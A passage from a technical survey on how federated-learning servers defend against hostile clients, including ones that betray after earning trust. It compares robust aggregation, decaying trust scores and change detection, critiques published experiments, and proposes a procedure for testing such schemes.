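The published rule gives every client the weight $1/n$. Replacing this with a capped trust weight $\omega_i$ is a simple extension that the published proofs do not cover, but client $i$ still contributes a shift of at most $\omega_i R$.

In the five-client example from the start, one client sends −18.8 and the others send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With $v = 1.0$ and $R = 0.5$, clipping shrinks the hostile client's difference of −19.8 to −0.5. With equal weights, the result is 0.86, compared with −3 for the plain average. The median gives 0.9, which is slightly better here, but clipping keeps part of every update, so it avoids the failure of the median and Krum on unbalanced digits.

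An honest hospital with rare data still loses influence. If its update is always 2.0 away from $v$, the server keeps only a quarter of the difference each round.

With a weight of 20% and a radius of 0.5, a betrayer can still push the model by 0.1 in the same direction in every round. The server therefore also needs a defence that uses information from earlier rounds, although this need not be a trust score.

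### Memory in the updates

With client momentum, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_i \leftarrow \beta\,m_i + (1-\beta)\,g_i$$

Here β plays the same role as λ, but it discounts old gradients instead of old outcomes. Suppose honest gradients have random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a hostile client adds a constant push of 0.3. The noise hides the push in any single round. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the noise in the averages falls to 0.23, so the push is 1.3 standard deviations. With β = 0.99, the push is 4.2 standard deviations. A robust rule can then limit the push much more effectively.

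A client that turns malicious gains nothing from its good record under this scheme, because the server keeps no score that a client could build up. The client can send any vector in place of its true average, but the robust rule treats that vector the same whether the client is new or has 200 good rounds behind it.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, after $T$ rounds with $n$ clients and a hostile share δ, the average squared gradient is at most of order

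$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

With 25 clients, two of them hostile, the term in brackets is 0.12 instead of 0.04, so reaching the same bound takes about three times as many rounds as without attackers. Their proof for centred clipping covers hostile shares of up to 10%, but most of their CIFAR-10 tests had five hostile clients out of 25, and one had 11. Momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases.

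### Adding up deviations

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, in which the server keeps a running sum of each client's gradients over a window of rounds. The server then picks a reference client whose sum is within a threshold of the sums of more than half the clients, and removes any client whose sum is more than twice that threshold away from the reference client's sum.

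After $t$ rounds, random noise of size 1 in an honest client's updates adds up to about $\sqrt{t}$, while a steady malicious push of 0.3 per round adds up to $0.3t$. Both totals are about 3 after 10 rounds, but after 100 rounds the noise is about 10 and the push is 30. SafeguardSGD adds up updates over two windows of different lengths. The proof relies on having both windows, and using both also helped against one of the attacks.

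Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a small betrayal attack, in which a client behaved honestly for half a pass through the training data and then attacked. Its deviation grew like an honest client's until the attack began, then grew in proportion to time, and the server detected it quickly. The honest phase earned the client no credit, whereas a long honest record does when Beta counts are not decayed.

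The main experiments had ten clients, four of them hostile. The final accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Attack | SafeguardSGD, two windows | Median | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift within the honest spread | 91.75 | 21.43 | 33.42 |
| Reversed gradients | 92.08 | 22.00 | 22.40 |
| Flipped labels | 92.44 | 31.93 | 91.66 |
| Old gradients | 91.42 | 29.43 | 77.27 |
| Reversed and scaled by 0.6 | 89.26 | 21.44 | 74.46 |

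Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Zeno scores gradients using a small sample of data, so it is not a memory-based method either. The last attack was designed to stay just inside SafeguardSGD's thresholds. The server caught none of the attackers, but the thresholds limited the loss in accuracy to about 2.4 percentage points. Setting them required a trial run of the task on an honest machine.

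SafeguardSGD normally removes a client permanently, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a high-risk decision. In a gentler version, the server readmits all removed clients at the end of each window. This lets a hospital return after its fault is fixed, but it also lets attackers return.

### What these guarantees assume

Both proofs assume that the set of hostile clients stays fixed. This still allows betrayal, because a Byzantine client may send anything, including honest updates for 200 rounds. A client that turns later counts as hostile from the start. The proofs' limit on the number of hostile clients therefore applies to all clients that ever misbehave, so seven hospitals that take turns attacking count as seven even if only one attacks at a time. The assumption of a fixed hostile set remains common, and *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under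 Adversaries* (2026) also makes it, for a system in which clients keep Beta-style evidence about one another's reports on the network.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studies clients that switch between honest and hostile behaviour. Long memory is then a problem, because a repaired client's running average still contains its old faults. In a run of 10,000 rounds, SafeguardSGD has a memory of about 316 rounds and momentum has one of about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

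Their own method, DynaBRO, needs only about nine. In each round the server draws a number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Honest clients send gradients computed from 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ batches of data, and the server applies a robust rule to each group to get $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$. It then uses

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\left(g^J - g^{J-1}\right)$$

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability of drawing $J$, so the differences add up, on average, to the result of a very large batch. The server therefore gets nearly the same accuracy without requesting a large batch every time. A filter also discards corrections that are too large. The method nearly matches the best rate for a fixed set of hostile clients if that set changes in at most about $\sqrt{T}$ of the $T$ rounds, for example 100 out of 10,000. With more changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

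All three analyses also assume that honest clients estimate the same gradient and differ only by random noise. Dorfman and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume a hard limit on that noise as well. Hospitals with different patients break the shared-gradient assumption. If a children's hospital differs from the rest by 0.3 in the same direction every round, its total deviation grows exactly as the attacker's does in the example above. A longer memory then makes the server more certain to mistake the hospital for an attacker, as it does with a trust score.

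### Losing trust faster than gaining it

A server that does use a trust score can make it fall faster than it rises. The simplest change to the decayed Beta update gives each bad round a weight $w$ greater than 1:

$$S \leftarrow \lambda S + s, \qquad F \leftarrow \lambda F + w f$$

The table shows the score of a client with a long clean record that starts to fail every round, with λ = 0.95 and a Beta(1, 1) prior.

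| Bad rounds | Score, $w = 1$ | Score, $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.825 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.469 |

The score falls below 0.5 after four bad rounds instead of 14. If the client then behaves well, it needs 30 good rounds to return to 0.8, compared with two under equal weighting.

False alarms also count five times as much. An ordinary honest client that the detector flags in 10% of rounds has an average trust score of about 0.65, compared with 0.86 under equal weighting. Its score is below 0.5 in about 9% of rounds, which would almost never happen under equal weighting. The hospital flagged in 40% of rounds averages about 0.25 instead of 0.59.

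The heavier weight adds no information about the client. Once a record is full, the score with $w = 5$ is below 0.5 exactly when the ordinary score is below about 0.80, so a server that uses scores only to block clients could make the same decisions by raising its threshold. The change matters more when the server weights updates by score. Over 14 bad rounds, the heavier weight lowers the sum of the betrayer's scores from about 10 to about 6, but it also lowers the honest clients' scores. Because weights depend on the ratios between scores, the betrayer's influence relative to the honest clients drops by only about a fifth.

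Younesi and colleagues made FLARE's upward step smaller than its downward step to stop attackers from recovering quickly. If a server used those steps, adding 0.05 for each clean round and subtracting 0.15 for each flag, the score of any client flagged in less than 25% of rounds would drift upwards. That would protect the ordinary honest client but drive down the hospital's score. If the detector catches 70% of bad updates and flags 10% of good ones, the rule would also protect a hostile client that attacks in just under a quarter of rounds. Harsh penalties work even less well with group blame, because in a scheme like Assumpcao and Villas's, most of them would fall on honest clients.

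An ordinary moving average lacks this asymmetry. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports a test in which 20% of clients began reversing their gradients at round 10. Their scores fell from 1 to below 0.3 by round 30, though some recovered temporarily when the attackers sent honest updates. According to the paper, its moving average, with a factor of 0.9, prevents rapid recovery. But if 0.9 is the weight on the old score, ten perfect rounds would raise a client's score from 0.3 to about 0.76. The test is also weak evidence about earned trust, since every client started with a score of 1.

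### TrustGuard and sudden changes

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), designed a score for networks whose members rate one another, with oscillating attackers in mind. In each time interval $i$, the score combines current behaviour $R_i$, history $H_i$ and the difference between them:

$$TV_i = \alpha R_i + \beta H_i + \gamma\,(R_i - H_i)$$

The weight γ takes a small value, $\gamma_1$, when behaviour improves and a larger one, $\gamma_2$, when it gets worse. One experiment uses α = 0.2, β = 0.8, $\gamma_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.2$. With these settings, a member with a perfect history that suddenly behaves as badly as possible drops from 1 to 0.6 in one interval, while a member with the worst possible history that suddenly behaves perfectly rises from 0 to only 0.25. The paper recommends making $\gamma_2$ larger than β, but this experiment does not. If it did, the first member's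 score would fall to zero or below in one interval.

The server can also calculate a client's history pessimistically by weighting each past interval by $1/R$, where $R$ is the score for that interval. This turns the average into a harmonic mean. If a client scored 0.9 in nine intervals and 0.1 in one, the ordinary mean is 0.82 but the harmonic mean is 0.5. A single score of zero would make the history zero, so a server with yes/no outcomes would have to group rounds into blocks or set a minimum score.

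Srivatsa and colleagues simulated 1,024 members and measured the penalty on an attacker as its average behaviour minus its average score, so the penalty is high when good behaviour earns little trust. When attackers changed behaviour every 10 time units, the penalties with histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02, while a score that did not adapt produced almost no penalty. At least some of the difference may come from other settings, since β was 0.8 with the shortest history and 0.9 with the longest. An attacker that knows the length of the history does best by changing behaviour at that same interval.

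TrustGuard summarises older intervals in progressively longer blocks, so eight stored numbers cover about 256 intervals. In a test with attackers that misbehaved for 100 time units, a ten-interval history let them regain trust in ten more units, and the summaries prevented this.

The members in these simulations rated each other often, so $R_i$ averaged many reports. A server usually gets one outcome per client per round. If it used that outcome as $R_i$, the trust score of an honest client with a history of 0.9 would drop to 0.54 at every false alarm. Averaging outcomes over ten rounds would make these drops smaller but delay the response to a real attack.

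### Allowing for a change in any round

Change detection is narrower than a trust score because it checks only whether a client's recent outcomes look hostile. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps one running total per client. With the earlier detector, which catches 70% of bad updates and flags 10% of good ones, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of hostility by 7 after a flag and divides them by 3 after a clean round. The server therefore adds ln 7, or 1.95, for a flag and subtracts ln 3, or 1.10, for a clean round, but never lets the total fall below zero. As a result, a client with 200 clean rounds has the same total as one with two. Three flags in a row would trigger an alarm set at 5.8.

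A two-state filter gives a probability instead of an alarm. It treats each client as honest or hostile and allows an honest client to turn hostile with probability $a$ in any round. If $h$ is the current probability of hostility, the server first allows for a switch and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$h' = h + a(1-h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \frac{h'\,p}{h'\,p + (1-h')\,f} \ \text{ after a flag}$$

After a clean round, $1-p$ and $1-f$ replace $p$ and $f$. With $a = 0.01$, a long clean record lowers $h$ to about 0.005 but no further, because there is always a chance that the client has just turned. The next table shows the effect of three consecutive flags after such a record. The last column gives the decayed Beta score with λ = 0.95, the value Jia and colleagues use.

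| Flags in a row | Probability of hostility | Chance that the next update passes, two-state filter | Same chance, decayed Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.955 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.825 |

After three flags, the client is probably hostile according to the filter, while its Beta score has barely moved. If the next four rounds are clean, the filter's probability of hostility drops to 0.67, 0.40, 0.19 and then 0.07, so a short run of false alarms does no lasting harm.

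The result does not depend heavily on $a$. A 1% chance per round is pessimistic, since 87% of clients would then turn during a 200-round run. With $a = 0.001$, the probability after three flags is 0.36, and a fourth raises it to 0.80. Each flag multiplies the odds by about seven, so a tenfold error in $a$ delays detection by little more than one round.

An honest client flagged independently in 10% of rounds has a 0.1% chance of being flagged in any particular three rounds in a row. The first such streak takes 1,110 rounds on average, but the chance of at least one in 200 rounds is about 16%, so about three of 20 honest hospitals would have one in that time. The hospital flagged in 40% of rounds would have its first streak after about 24 rounds on average. A server should therefore respond to a high probability by holding back the client's updates and checking them, rather than banning the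 client.

The filter is weaker against on-off attacks. If the detector flags a client every third round, the filter's estimate of the probability that the client is hostile never rises above 0.34, because two clean rounds more than cancel one flag. The decayed Beta score would settle at about 0.65 and reveal the pattern. The two methods work well together because the filter detects sudden changes and the Beta score detects a persistently poor record.

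The next steps listed in Sassone's *Exponential Decay in Probabilistic Trust Models* include using a hidden Markov model as the trust model itself. The two-state filter is the smallest model of that kind.

### Minimising the worst betrayal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning* (2024), were among the first to address betrayal directly in federated learning. They score clients with a Dirichlet distribution over three levels of satisfaction and a decay factor of 0.9. The server excludes clients below a minimum score and then chooses weights $p_k$ that minimise the worst loss any one client could cause by turning:

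$$\min_{p}\ \max_k\ \left\{A_1\,p_k\sigma_k + A_2\,(p_k\sigma_k)^2\right\}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the random noise that a betrayer adds, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are constants. The average trust score, weighted by $p_k$, must also be at least θ, so the server cannot give too much weight to clients with low trust scores.

The paper's formula for the noise undermines this objective. It sets

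$$\sigma_k = \frac{2\rho\sqrt{2M\log(1.25/\zeta)}}{p_k\,\epsilon_k D}$$

where ρ bounds the size of the model's parameters, $M$ is the number of rounds, $D$ is the total number of examples, and $\epsilon_k$ and ζ describe the attack. Multiplying by $p_k$ cancels the weight:

$$p_k\sigma_k = \frac{2\rho\sqrt{2M\log(1.25/\zeta)}}{\epsilon_k D}$$

The loss from a selected client is therefore the same whatever its weight. The server could reduce the worst case by leaving out certain clients, but not by reweighting those it keeps. The formula resembles one for adding privacy noise, where a client with less data needs more noise, but an attacker has no reason to follow the formula.

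The method makes more sense if $\sigma_k$ is a fixed number, and the simulations may have treated it that way, since one of them varies σ directly. With equal noise across clients, the server would then minimise the largest weight, which caps every client's weight as low as the trust requirement allows. Suppose three clients have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Equal weights give an average trust of 0.7. If the required average θ is 0.75, the best weights are 39%, 39% and 22%.

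Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the policy on MNIST with 50 clients. One trusted client turned and added Gaussian noise to its model. The policy's training loss was lower than with no defence and higher than with no attack. The test included no other comparisons, so it does not show whether the optimised weights did better than a median, a simple cap or the trust threshold alone. Random noise from one client in 50 is also easy to defend against, because averaging dilutes it and it does not push the model in a consistent direction.

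### Learning when to change trust

Palit treats defence as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The server updates its belief about each client using three signals: the direction of the client's update, its length and its effect on validation accuracy. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns which actions bring the highest long-term reward, then chooses whether to raise, lower or keep the client's trust score. The reward increases with accuracy and correct penalties, and decreases with unnecessary interventions and successful attacks.

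Such a controller could in principle learn to react quickly when a client turns malicious, but the belief update doesn't allow for that switch. It only multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the latest signals, so a long clean record can make a client look almost certainly benign. Adding the first step of the two-state filter would fix this. The omission matters even in Palit's setup, which assigns malicious clients anew in each round.

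The experiments used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five per round, for 50 rounds. The defence did not stop the attack from building up in the main test, where the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 43% in the last, while accuracy on clean images reached 62%. In a separate comparison, three other controllers had lower average backdoor success, between 27% and 36%, but their models were only about 16% accurate, which is too low to be useful.

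Palit did not compare the network with a median, a weight cap or an ordinary trust score, or test it against clients that behave well at first and then attack. Dropping the validation signal raised the attack's success from 43% to 45%, and using only the direction of each client's update raised it to 47%. The paper presents these reduced versions as a stand-in for secure aggregation, but under secure aggregation the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't see even one client's direction.

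## Testing a trust scheme and judging published results

A trust score matters most when a client earns trust and then attacks. Many published tests start the attack in the first round, when no client has a record, so they mainly measure how good the detector is. A more useful test lets attackers build up a score first, then measures the harm as it happens.

### A test procedure

Suppose a server trains with 20 clients, two of them hostile, for 200 rounds. The tester first fixes the detector's settings and runs it with all trust scores held equal, so the scores cannot influence its decisions. The data should be non-IID and include at least one honest client with unusual data.

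Over 200 rounds, the 18 honest clients produce 3,600 outcomes, enough to measure an average false-positive rate of 10% to within about one percentage point. But the average can stay low even when one client is flagged far more often than the rest. If the detector flags 17 honest clients in 10% of rounds and the last one in 40%, the average is only 11.7%. The tester should therefore report a rate for each client, even though 200 rounds measure it only to within 4 to 7 points. The tester should also report the true-positive rate separately for each attack and each third of training, because updates shrink as the model converges and a detector may then miss more malicious ones.

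The tester then runs several versions of the system: a plain average, robust aggregation alone, the same robust rule with an undecayed trust score, and the robust rule with a decaying trust score at λ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. All versions use the same data split, starting model, random seeds and attack. The second and third versions differ only in the trust score, so comparing them shows what the score adds. If the tester picks the best λ from these runs, they should check it on new seeds, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

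Each version faces four kinds of attacker:

- **Constant.** The client attacks in every round from the first.
- **Betrayal.** Separate runs start the attack at rounds 20, 100 and 181.
- **On-off.** The client attacks whenever its score would stay above the server's threshold afterwards.
- **Rejoining.** The client returns under a new name each time the server excludes it.

The attackers should know λ and the threshold, and try mild updates as well as crude ones. A run without attackers shows how many honest clients the scheme wrongly excludes.

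A few runs can't rule out rare mistakes. If five runs with 18 honest clients each end without a wrong exclusion, the true rate of wrong exclusions could still be about 3%, even if all 90 cases were independent. Clients in the same run share a model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### What to measure

Exclusion delay is the number of rounds from a client's first bad update to its exclusion. If training ends before the client is excluded, the tester should record the run as "not excluded". Leaving it out of the average would make a slow scheme look fast.

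A client can do harm during this delay even if its weight is falling. Its influence is the sum of its weights over the rounds in which it sends bad updates:

$$I = \sum_{t \in B} \omega_{a,t}$$

Here $B$ is the set of bad rounds and $\omega_{a,t}$ is the attacker's weight in round $t$. An influence of 1 is equivalent to one round in which the attacker alone supplied the average. If a client rejoins under a new identity, the sum covers all its identities. The measure is only meaningful if the server also limits the length of updates.

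The tester should evaluate the model after every round and report the lowest accuracy or the highest backdoor success, along with the final value. The last measure is the share of honest clients that the server excludes at any point. A scheme can reduce a client's weight to almost nothing without formally excluding it, so the tester could count a client as excluded if its weight falls below a tenth of what its data alone would give it.

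### How final accuracy can hide a burst

The next table applies these measures to a simple calculated example. Ten clients have equal amounts of data, and one of them behaves well for 100 rounds, attacks for up to 20 rounds and then behaves well again. The detector makes no mistakes, but its results arrive after the server has combined each round's updates, so only the trust score limits the attack. The prior is Beta(1, 1), and the server excludes clients with trust scores below 0.5.

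Accuracy without an attack is 90%. In each round, the model recovers a tenth of the accuracy it has lost, and a bad update with a weight of 10% then lowers its accuracy by another five points. The last column comes from a separate calculation for the honest hospital that the detector flags in 40% of rounds.

| Version | Exclusion delay | Influence | Worst accuracy | Final accuracy | Chance that the hospital is below 0.5 late in training |
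|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust score | Not excluded | 2.00 | 46.1% | 90.0% | – |
| Undecayed score | Not excluded | 1.85 | 50.5% | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| λ = 0.95 | 14 rounds | 1.07 | 62.8% | 90.0% | 10% |
| λ = 0.9 | 7 rounds | 0.55 | 70.3% | 90.0% | 19% |

All four versions reach the same final accuracy because at least 80 honest rounds follow the attack. If a paper reported only this figure, readers would conclude that the trust score made no difference or that every version defended the model perfectly. However, the worst accuracy differs by 24 points across the versions. Anyone who used the model or stopped training around round 120 would have had a badly damaged model.

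If the same attack starts at round 181, leaving less time to recover, the final accuracies are about 46%, 49%, 76% and 85%. The last column shows the drawback of faster forgetting, which would not appear in a test where all honest clients have similar data.

### Hybrid Reputation Aggregation

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) combines a grade for the current round with a reputation from earlier ones. The server finds the geometric median of the clients' parameters, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A client whose parameters lie within a distance of 3 from this point gets a grade φ of 1, a client at 7 or beyond gets 0, and the grade falls linearly in between. The reputation $r_j$ is a moving average of the grades, with weight ρ on the old reputation.

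The server weights each client by $r_j\varphi_j$. A client with a reputation of 0.8 at a distance of 5 has a relative weight of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. At a distance of 7 its weight would be zero even with a perfect reputation, so good past behaviour cannot get an extreme update into the model. But a trusted client that attacks with updates within a distance of 3 keeps its full weight, and its reputation stays high.

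Sheikhi and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate normal network traffic from attacks. One dataset came from a private 5G testbed and had 1.9 million records after preparation. The other, NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018, is a public intrusion-detection dataset with 8.4 million records. Ten clients with non-IID data trained for 20 rounds, and they repeated the experiment five times. Hostile clients flipped labels, added noise, planted a backdoor, reversed and enlarged their updates, or sent very large changes as a stand-in for a Sybil attack, in which one attacker controls many identities.

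| Method | 5G accuracy | Intrusion accuracy | Intrusion F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reputation Aggregation | 98.66% | 96.60% | 0.868 |
| Bulyan | 96.15% | 88.73% | 0.391 |
| Median | 71.24% | 57.15% | 0.215 |
| Geometric median | 53.31% | 86.75% | 0.015 |
| Plain average | 47.31% | 65.11% | 0.019 |
| Krum | 23.73% | 49.10% | 0.216 |

Bulyan selects updates much as Krum does and then takes a trimmed mean of them. It keeps no history, yet on the 5G data it comes within 2.5 points of the new method.

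Accuracy is a misleading measure for the intrusion results. The published precision and recall imply that about 12% of the records are attacks, so a model that labeled every record harmless would be about 88% accurate. The geometric median's 86.75% accuracy is therefore worthless, as its F1 score of 0.015 confirms. The new method beats Bulyan by eight points in accuracy, but by a much larger margin in F1 score.

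Sheikhi and colleagues also removed each component in turn on the 5G data, with 70% of the clients hostile. Accuracy fell from 98.66% to 84.77% without reputation, and to 78.52% when the server used reputation but ignored the current grade. Trust schemes need this kind of comparison. The first result favours keeping a history, and the second supports testing every update, however good its sender's record.

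The size of the benefit is less certain. The geometric median is a doubtful reference when seven of ten clients are hostile. Used on its own, it averaged 53% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so it is hard to see how a method that measures every client against it reached 98.66% with a reported standard deviation of 0.0000 over five runs. Some other figures are also inconsistent. The trimmed mean's reported 5G accuracy is 22.85%, but its precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.50 would require at least 46%.

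A separate test varied the distance at which the grade starts to fall and the distance at which it reaches zero. Keeping the starting distance at 3 and raising the zero distance from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy to 72.60%. The paper attributes this to the exclusion of too many honest updates, but a higher limit excludes fewer updates, so the more likely cause is that more of the hostile updates got through. The reputation was still active in this test and did not make up for the weaker filter.

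None of the reported experiments describes an attacker that behaves well before attacking. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that a client could build trust and then attack selectively, and they suggest forgetting factors as one possible remedy. Their moving average already discounts older evidence, but the paper gives no value for ρ, so readers cannot calculate how quickly it does so.

### Secure-CHG

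In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a problem they call late-stage failure. As a model converges, honest updates become small and noisy, and an attacker can keep its updates equally small. Tests based on distance or direction then do little to distinguish the two. Under a trust score, a client's record would therefore improve just as its attacks become harder to detect.

Their server uses two statistical filters early in training. When the loss stops falling quickly, the server switches to a score based on each client's contribution. Every client uploads its update, its training loss $h_k$ and the gradient of the model's last layer, and the server multiplies the loss by the gradient to get a vector $x_k$. A client training on wrong labels should still have a high loss when honest clients no longer do, so multiplying by the loss is meant to make its gradient stand out.

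For any group $S$ of clients, the server defines the value

$$U(S) = \|\alpha\|^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} x_k - \alpha\right\|^2$$

where α is the average of all the vectors. A group is valuable if its own average is close to α. A client's contribution is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to $U$ over every order in which the clients could join the group. Che and colleagues derive a formula that avoids checking every order.

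For example, if three clients have one-dimensional values of 2, 2 and −1, α is 1. The first two get contributions of 0.71 each and the third gets −0.42, so the server gives the third client no credit for the round.

The server scales the positive contributions and removes the weakest ones to get each client's share $w_k$ for the round. It then updates a moving average $T_k$ and calculates the final weight:

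$$T_k \leftarrow 0.9\,T_k + 0.1\,w_k, \qquad \omega_k \propto \max\left(0,\ w_k + \gamma\,(T_k - \bar T)\right)$$

The factor of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 0.9, $\bar T$ is the average trust, and γ sets how much a client's record counts. A trusted client can keep some weight even in a round where the server gives it no credit. With ten clients, $\bar T$ is 0.1. If γ = 1 and a client with $T_k = 0.15$ turns malicious and gets a share of zero each round, its weights in the next three rounds are 3.5%, 2.2% and 0.9%, and then zero. Its remaining influence is therefore small and brief, provided the server detects every bad update.

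The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. The figures are averages over rounds 21 to 50. Attack success is the share of dog images that the model classifies as cats.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on dogs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60.45% | 19.52% | 47.12% |
| Median | 60.45% | 28.03% | 34.82% |
| Multi-Krum | 61.14% | 27.56% | 41.97% |
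| Early filters only | 61.29% | 35.79% | 33.06% |
| Contribution score only | 52.62% | 0.01% | 67.31% |
| Secure-CHG | 60.50% | 49.87% | 18.84% |

Overall accuracy was almost identical for the plain average and Secure-CHG, but the attack succeeded two and a half times as often against the plain average. Used alone, the contribution score did worse than no defence because hostile clients gained high scores early in training. The early filters prevented this. In a separate backdoor test, attack success over rounds 31 to 80 averaged 9.38% against Secure-CHG, 23.43% against the plain average and 20.27% against the trimmed mean.

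The advantage was less clear on other data. On medical images, attack success was 8.88% with Secure-CHG and 9.47% with no defence. On images of steel defects, attack success was 24.88% with Secure-CHG and 31.52% with the median, but the median had higher overall accuracy and classified more of the attacked images correctly.

The biggest weakness is that clients supply the evidence themselves. A hostile client could calculate its loss and last-layer gradient from clean data and send them with a harmful update. If the server scores only those two items, as the definition of $x_k$ implies, the client would look honest. The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything it uploads, but the experiments do not include false reports. An honest hospital with difficult cases could also be mistaken for an attacker, because its loss may stay high. Che and colleagues list separating such hospitals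 from attackers as future work.

The paper's threat model explicitly includes a client that stays dormant, builds up trust and attacks late. But the paper describes no experiment with such a client, and a plot from round 5 already shows the malicious updates as outliers. The experiments also lack a version without the moving average, so they do not show whether trust from earlier rounds helped.

### Experiments with delayed or intermittent attackers

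Some papers describe betrayal attacks but report no results for them. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries*, by Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, uses the name "pretense attack" for betrayal after a fixed number of honest rounds. The introduction lists this attack among those tested, but the evaluation names only label flipping and random noise.

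The paper's server keeps a moving average of each client's trust, but uses only the average across all participating clients to help choose the round's aggregation rule. If one of ten clients turned hostile and its trust fell from 1 to 0, that average would drop by 0.1 without identifying the client. The paper reports 97.7% accuracy on MNIST and 80.5% on CIFAR-10 with two of ten clients hostile, compared with 95.2% and 77.6% for FLTrust. It also says its numbers agree with cited papers or come from a "careful synthesis" of their figures, so some may not be new measurements.

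Bouchiha and Blanc ran delayed attacks in 2026, with backdoors active only between rounds 60 and 80, and the paper includes a sensitivity analysis of this window. Training lasted 100 rounds on the clothing and traffic-sign images and 200 on CIFAR-10, leaving the model 20 rounds to recover on the first two datasets and 120 on the third. Differences in final backdoor success across the datasets would therefore reflect both the strength of the defence and the time left for recovery.

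Six attackers active for 21 rounds send 126 harmful updates. If the true-positive rates measured on the non-IID clothing images hold throughout those rounds, the R2-NNM filter would miss about five of these updates and AutoDFL about 64. These estimates describe how well the filters handle a delayed attack, but not how fast the trust score reacts to one, because the published reputations come from simulated constant attacks.

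The memory in this scheme also changes during training. The server gives the old score a weight λ of $0.95(1-\gamma_t)$, where $\gamma_t$ starts near zero and grows as reputation begins to influence the filter. If $\gamma_t$ reached 0.5, λ would be 0.475 and the effective memory would be about two observations. A client that turned malicious late in training would then lose its good record much faster than it would at the starting weight of 0.95.

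FLARE's test included on-off attackers that are harmful in 30% of rounds. An average client took part in only 20 of the 200 rounds, so each attacker sent about six bad updates. Younesi and colleagues also define a measure that would reveal short bursts of attack, which is the share of rounds in which hostile clients reduce the model's performance by more than 5%.

Removing FLARE's reputation decay lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on average in tests with random-noise attackers. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients hostile, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.6%. Younesi and colleagues say that removing decay does more harm under the on-off attack, which makes sense if decay stops clients from quickly regaining trust.

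Testing at a single attack rate can be misleading. With FLARE's step sizes, scores drift upwards for clients flagged in less than 25% of rounds. A test at 30% alone could therefore make the scheme look safe against on-off attacks, even though an attacker who attacked slightly less often would keep a high score indefinitely.

The test of the post-quantum framework described earlier also delayed its attack, but only until round 10.

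### Nine recent schemes compared

In the table, λ denotes decay. The last column covers any method, including FLTrust, that limits harmful updates without a trust record from earlier rounds.

| Scheme | Evidence used | Decay | Attack schedule tested | Robust baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) | Three levels of satisfaction | 0.9 | One trusted client turns | No |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Cosine with the new global model | 0.9, if an ordinary moving average | Constant | Yes |
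| Sheikhi and colleagues (2025) | Distance from the geometric median | Moving average, value not given | No good phase described | Yes |
| Younesi and colleagues (2025) | Consistency, distance and timing | 0.7 for consistency; steps of +0.05 and −0.15 | Constant, and harmful in 30% of rounds | Yes |
| Palit (2025) | Direction, length and validation accuracy | No fixed factor | Hostile clients chosen anew each round | No |
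| Ahmed and colleagues (2025) | Validation loss, cosine and length | Moving average, value not given | Good phase defined, no separate result | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues (2026) | Majority vote on public images | 0.95 | Constant failure rate | Yes |
| Che and colleagues (2026) | Loss-weighted gradients | 0.9 | Good phase defined, no result described | Yes |
| Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) | Distance and the filter's decision | Starts at 0.95, then falls | Backdoors in rounds 60 to 80; another attack throughout | Yes |

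Seven of the nine schemes were compared with a robust baseline. Two of the nine were tested against clients that became malicious after a period of good behaviour, and of those two, only Bouchiha and Blanc's was also compared with a robust baseline.
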